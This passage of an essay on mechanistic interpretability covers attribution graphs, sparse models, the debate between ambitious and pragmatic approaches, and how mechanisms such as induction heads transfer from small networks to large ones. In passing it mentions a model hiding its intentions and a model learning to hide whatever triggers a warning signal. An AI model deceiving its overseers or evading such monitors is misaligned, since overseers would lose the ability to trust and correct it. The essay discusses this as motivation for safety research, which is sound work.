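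For example, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model produced "Sacramento". The researchers ran this perturbation test on a model in public use, which is more than anyone had done with the full explanation of a 432-parameter network, though the test covered only one sentence.

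The graphs leave a lot out. Anthropic's researchers said they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that a question a few dozen words long took hours of work. The replacement is also only a rough copy. When the company Goodfire repeated the method in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, its best replacement was 59 per cent accurate on individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gao and colleagues point out that the original method did not fully explain what determines which earlier words the model uses. Anthropic's researchers later made progress on this.

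Work published in 2026 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes a further difficulty, interference. A model has more features than it has room for, so they share space, and two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection between them. A researcher who looked only at the weights would think this connection had a role that it does not have. This is why the graphs usually have to be drawn one question at a time. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, weight-sparse models avoid the problem because most of their connections do not exist.

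In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's own units can give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are programs that re-describe a model's activity as a mixture of a few features. They also built a method for tracing circuits through these units. If it holds up, researchers could study the model itself and worry less about how well a replacement matches it.

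### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That December it argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers pick a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it and use the simplest method that works. Nanda, who leads the team, produced the best-known explanation of a small network, but he no longer thinks complete explanation should be the main goal.

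Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defended the goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance if a model were hiding its intentions. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

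Gao thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen large components, and Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen small ones. Gao favours starting with small models, since an explained version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to explain its successor. But Gao also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation yet devised.

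In a reply to the essay, one reader argued that a person cannot hold all the detail in a large model, because the model has absorbed much of the detail of the world. Even to answer one question at a time, the reader argued, a person would need to know about the whole model to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. If the aim is only a more reliable answer than other methods give, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious.

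That seems right about certainty, but it understates the value of a better answer. Another reader pointed out that training a model to avoid triggering a warning signal may teach it to hide whatever set off the signal. A researcher who understood the cause could fix it directly, so ambitious work could achieve more if anyone can finish it in time. A third reader wanted to start again with one-layer models, explain them fully, and then move to two layers and four, which is as close to the worm-first position as anyone in this field comes.

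The two disputes only partly overlap. Gao recognises that Anthropic's attribution graphs are an ambitious project on large models. The pragmatic approach leads more naturally to large models, because the safety problems are in those models.

### Do huge networks have short explanations?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their main argument is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a compression of more than a billion to one were possible, they argue, developers could probably have made the model far smaller already. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem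 would have been solved long ago.

They add that a short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They also think the field's record is poor. One method for showing which parts of a picture mattered to a network gave much the same results after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. They recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

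This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument about trained networks, and it is convincing if the explanation must fit in a single paragraph. But few ambitious researchers need an explanation that short. Engineers understand programs with millions of lines of code without keeping them all in mind, because they can look up the part they need. ARC's standard is looser still, since the explanation may contain as many bits as training put into the network, and an algorithm can read it. The argument from size does not rule out an explanation of that kind, though ARC's trouble with a network of 432 parameters suggests it will be hard to achieve.

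The sparse models give some support to both sides. They show that a network can do simple tasks in a way people can follow, but that working this way takes far more computation, as one would expect if a model's abilities depend partly on how tangled it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

The point about unusual cases is also an objection to the top-down approach. A pattern of activity that represents honesty is a short summary of what a model does, and it can fail on inputs unlike those researchers used to find it.

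### What has carried over from small networks to large ones

Methods are the clearest example of something that has carried over from small networks to large ones. For example, silencing combinations of parts was used on a network with one hidden unit and later on a model with 56 billion parameters. But nobody knows the right answer for the large model, so the results need checking in other ways.

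Some specific mechanisms have carried over as well. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in two-layer transformers that they called an induction head. It finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" appears. The researchers later found induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They had strong causal evidence of what the heads do in small models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones.

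For addition, findings from a small network carried over only partly to larger models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers partly as angles and seem to add by rotating them, much as Nanda's small network did. But in Anthropic's attribution graphs of a Claude model adding 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5. A researcher who knew only the small network would have had a good idea of what to look for, but would have missed part of the method.

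Transfer from small models to much larger ones can fail. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. They used methods for finding circuits, most of which had been developed on small models. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers took months to find a group of components that seemed to be responsible. When they changed the format of the questions slightly, these components explained the model's answers less well, so other parts must have been involved.

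Drori's circuits, found in two-layer models with about a million non-zero weights, failed in much the same way when the sentences changed. Drori could repeat the search 100 times and compare each result with what the full model did, which would take far more compute on Chinchilla. Researchers will therefore learn more, and sooner, from the small model about whether a method for finding circuits can be trusted. But they cannot learn from it which other parts of Chinchilla were involved.
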